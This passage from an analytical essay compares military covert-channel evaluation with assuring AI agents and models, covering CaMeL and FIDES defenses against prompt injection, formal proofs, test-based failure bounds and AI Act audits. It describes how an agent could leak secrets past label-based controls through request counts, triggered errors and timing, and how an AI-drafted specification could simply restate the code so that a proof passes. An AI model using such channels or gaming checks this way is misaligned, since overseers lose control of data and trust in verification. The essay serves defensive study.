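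*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, predicts that better models will lose less performance under it because they will be better at planning and writing code. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that developers can check an agent's plan before it runs.

#### The channels that labels miss

These systems also have the weakness Lampson identified. Tallam and Miller describe three ways an agent could leak a secret without passing labeled data to anyone. In the first, a program sends a harmless web request repeatedly, with the number of requests equal to a secret number, and whoever runs the website can count them. If the secret is between 0 and 1,023, the count reveals ten bits, as in Saltzer's file-counting example. In the second, an error occurs only when a secret meets some condition, so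 whether the error occurs reveals one bit. The third is a timing channel, in which a secret determines how long the program takes.

The remedies Tallam and Miller suggest are also familiar. Developers could limit repetitions, combine many requests into one, make every outcome take the same time, or give programs less accurate clocks. Tallam and Miller do not estimate how fast the channels could transmit data before or after these changes, although a vendor at B2 would have had to do so for storage channels.

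FIDES's formal guarantee has a related limit. Costa and colleagues show that its label tracking can enforce "explicit secrecy" and rules that forbid particular actions. Explicit secrecy covers the data a program passes along, but not everything an observer could infer from the program's decision to act, as with the flow from v to w in `if v = k then w := b`. The guarantee is therefore weaker than noninterference, although they consider it sufficient to stop most practical prompt injection attacks.

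A certifier could still evaluate such a system much as under the Orange Book. The interpreter and the policy checker are ordinary programs that together form a small trusted computing base, and their code can be compared with a written specification. Tallam and Miller also recommend proving noninterference for CaMeL's interpreter, because the existing evidence comes from test results. The proof would not cover the language model, which would be treated as an unexamined application.

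### Cheaper proofs and the choice of property

AI systems now write computer-checkable proofs of major mathematical theorems. In the 1980s, the obstacles to proving software included slow work and a shortage of specialists, and AI could remove both. If AI systems can do most of the work, a vendor could prove more of a product and repeat the proof for each new version.

An evaluator would not have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, because a proof checker, a comparatively simple program, confirms that each step follows from the ones before. A false proof should fail the check whether the error was careless or deliberate, and whether a person or a machine wrote it. The evaluator could therefore repeat the check with little effort, even if the vendor needed a lot of work to find the proof.

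Mathematicians, however, usually agree on what a famous conjecture means before anyone proves it, while the buyer of a program has no such agreed statement. Someone has to decide which properties matter, state them precisely, and make sure that the formal description matches the product.

According to LOCK's records, formal verification took only about 18 percent of the hours spent on formal work. Formal work added 58 percent to the cost of the trusted software. It would have added 48 percent without the cost of the proofs, and 34 percent without the cost of matching the specifications to the code as well. The remaining 34 percent covered writing specifications and supporting lemmas, the intermediate results on which the proofs relied. AI could probably write many of the lemmas too, but the records do not show how much time they took.

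AI can also draft specifications, but it could repeat the Autodin II project's mistake and derive a specification from the finished code, then prove that the code satisfied it. If the program leaked secrets through an error message, the specification would probably include that message, and the proof would succeed. A person who knew what the program was supposed to do would still have to read the specification.

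seL4 shows that even a careful choice of property has limits. Unlimited free proofs of its information-flow theorem would not have found its timing channels, which lay outside the model. To address those channels, researchers needed a different property and, in some cases, different hardware.

### The two cases compared

Covert channel analysis differs in important ways from a formal requirement for a trained model. Controls around an AI agent, such as those in CaMeL and FIDES, resemble the older case more closely:

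| Point of comparison | Covert channel analysis | A trained model | Controls around an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definable policy | Labels with fixed rules | Available for some narrow tasks; disputed for general use | Labels and rules for each tool |
| A specification that matches the product | Required, but often incomplete or out of date | None for the model's learned behavior | Possible for the interpreter and policy checker |
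| A measurable residual risk | Bits per second for each known channel | Failure rates in tests | Bits per second, in principle |
| Pace of releases | Slower than AI, but too fast for evaluators | New versions and settings within days or weeks | Possibly slower, since the controls need not change with the model |
| Who pays | Vendors for the analysis; the government for the evaluation | Usually the developer | The developer or the company that uses the agent |
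| Who can check | A small government team with the source code | Few outsiders with enough access | Anyone with the code and the necessary skill |

#### Policy and specification

Computer scientists formalized classifications and clearances that the military already used. Users disliked the resulting rules, but an evaluator could determine whether a program had broken them. Few of the properties people want from an AI model have such rules. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the provider of a hiring system must decide what level is appropriate and defend that decision.

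The comparison fails most clearly because a trained model has no top-level specification against which to check its parameters. The specifications of SCOMP and the VAX kernel were incomplete, but programmers had written both systems to do particular things. A trained model's behavior comes instead from adjusting a very large number of numerical parameters until the model performs well on examples. A developer can specify the arithmetic that turns an input into an output, and could even prove that the software performs it correctly, but this would not show whether the output was true, fair or safe.

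Information-flow analysis of the model itself would not fill the gap. In a typical language model, every part of the input can influence each word of the output, so a flow tool would have to label every output as highly as the most secret input. Once a model had read one Top Secret document, the tool would flag almost any answer to an uncleared user as an illegal flow, even if the answer revealed nothing. Analysts could dismiss SCOMP's false flows by reading the code, but a model's parameters contain no access checks they could cite. This is why FIDES and CaMeL keep sensitive data away from the model or restrict what it can do afterward.

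#### Measuring what remains

Covert channel bandwidth was an imperfect measure of risk, but a site could use it to calculate how long a key would stay secret. The usual measure for an AI model is the share of tests it fails, which is harder to turn into a limit.

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5 percent gives an upper limit on p, with 95 percent confidence, of approximately:

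p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 successful tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent, or 300 failures a day for a service that answers a million questions a day. This limit holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the questions people ask. An attacker looks for questions that make the model fail. As with Hu's test of fuzzy time, someone else might do better than the testers.

#### Releases, money and access

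Audits of AI companies could go out of date even faster than Orange Book ratings did. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those no longer hold. The AI Act is less strict, requiring a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" but exempting changes that the provider planned for in the original assessment. Providers therefore need not repeat the process after each update, but the exemption depends on how well they can foresee the effects of retraining.

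AI developers are in a stronger financial position than the vendors of secure operating systems were. They already build their products for a mass market, so even an audit costing several million dollars a year would be a minor expense for the largest of them. The AI Act also applies to everyone who sells a high-risk system in the EU, so a provider cannot avoid its requirements by finding a less demanding customer, as Orange Book vendors could. However, legislators have already postponed these requirements and might do so again.

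Who pays for an evaluation affects the evaluator's independence as well as the vendor's costs. The National Computer Security Center evaluated products free of charge, so its staff did not depend on vendors for income. Brundage and colleagues would allow the audited company to pay at the lower levels, with safeguards such as disclosure of financial ties, but would require someone else to pay from AAL-3 upward.

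The center's evaluators often lacked experience, but at the higher classes they had access to the code and the specification. Under the AI Act, most providers of stand-alone systems check their own work, and a notified body may never see the model. Even with full access, outsiders would have no agreed method of determining a property such as honesty from a model's parameters. A machine-checked proof would be easier to assess independently, provided the company published the specification and someone could show that the specification matched the system people were using.
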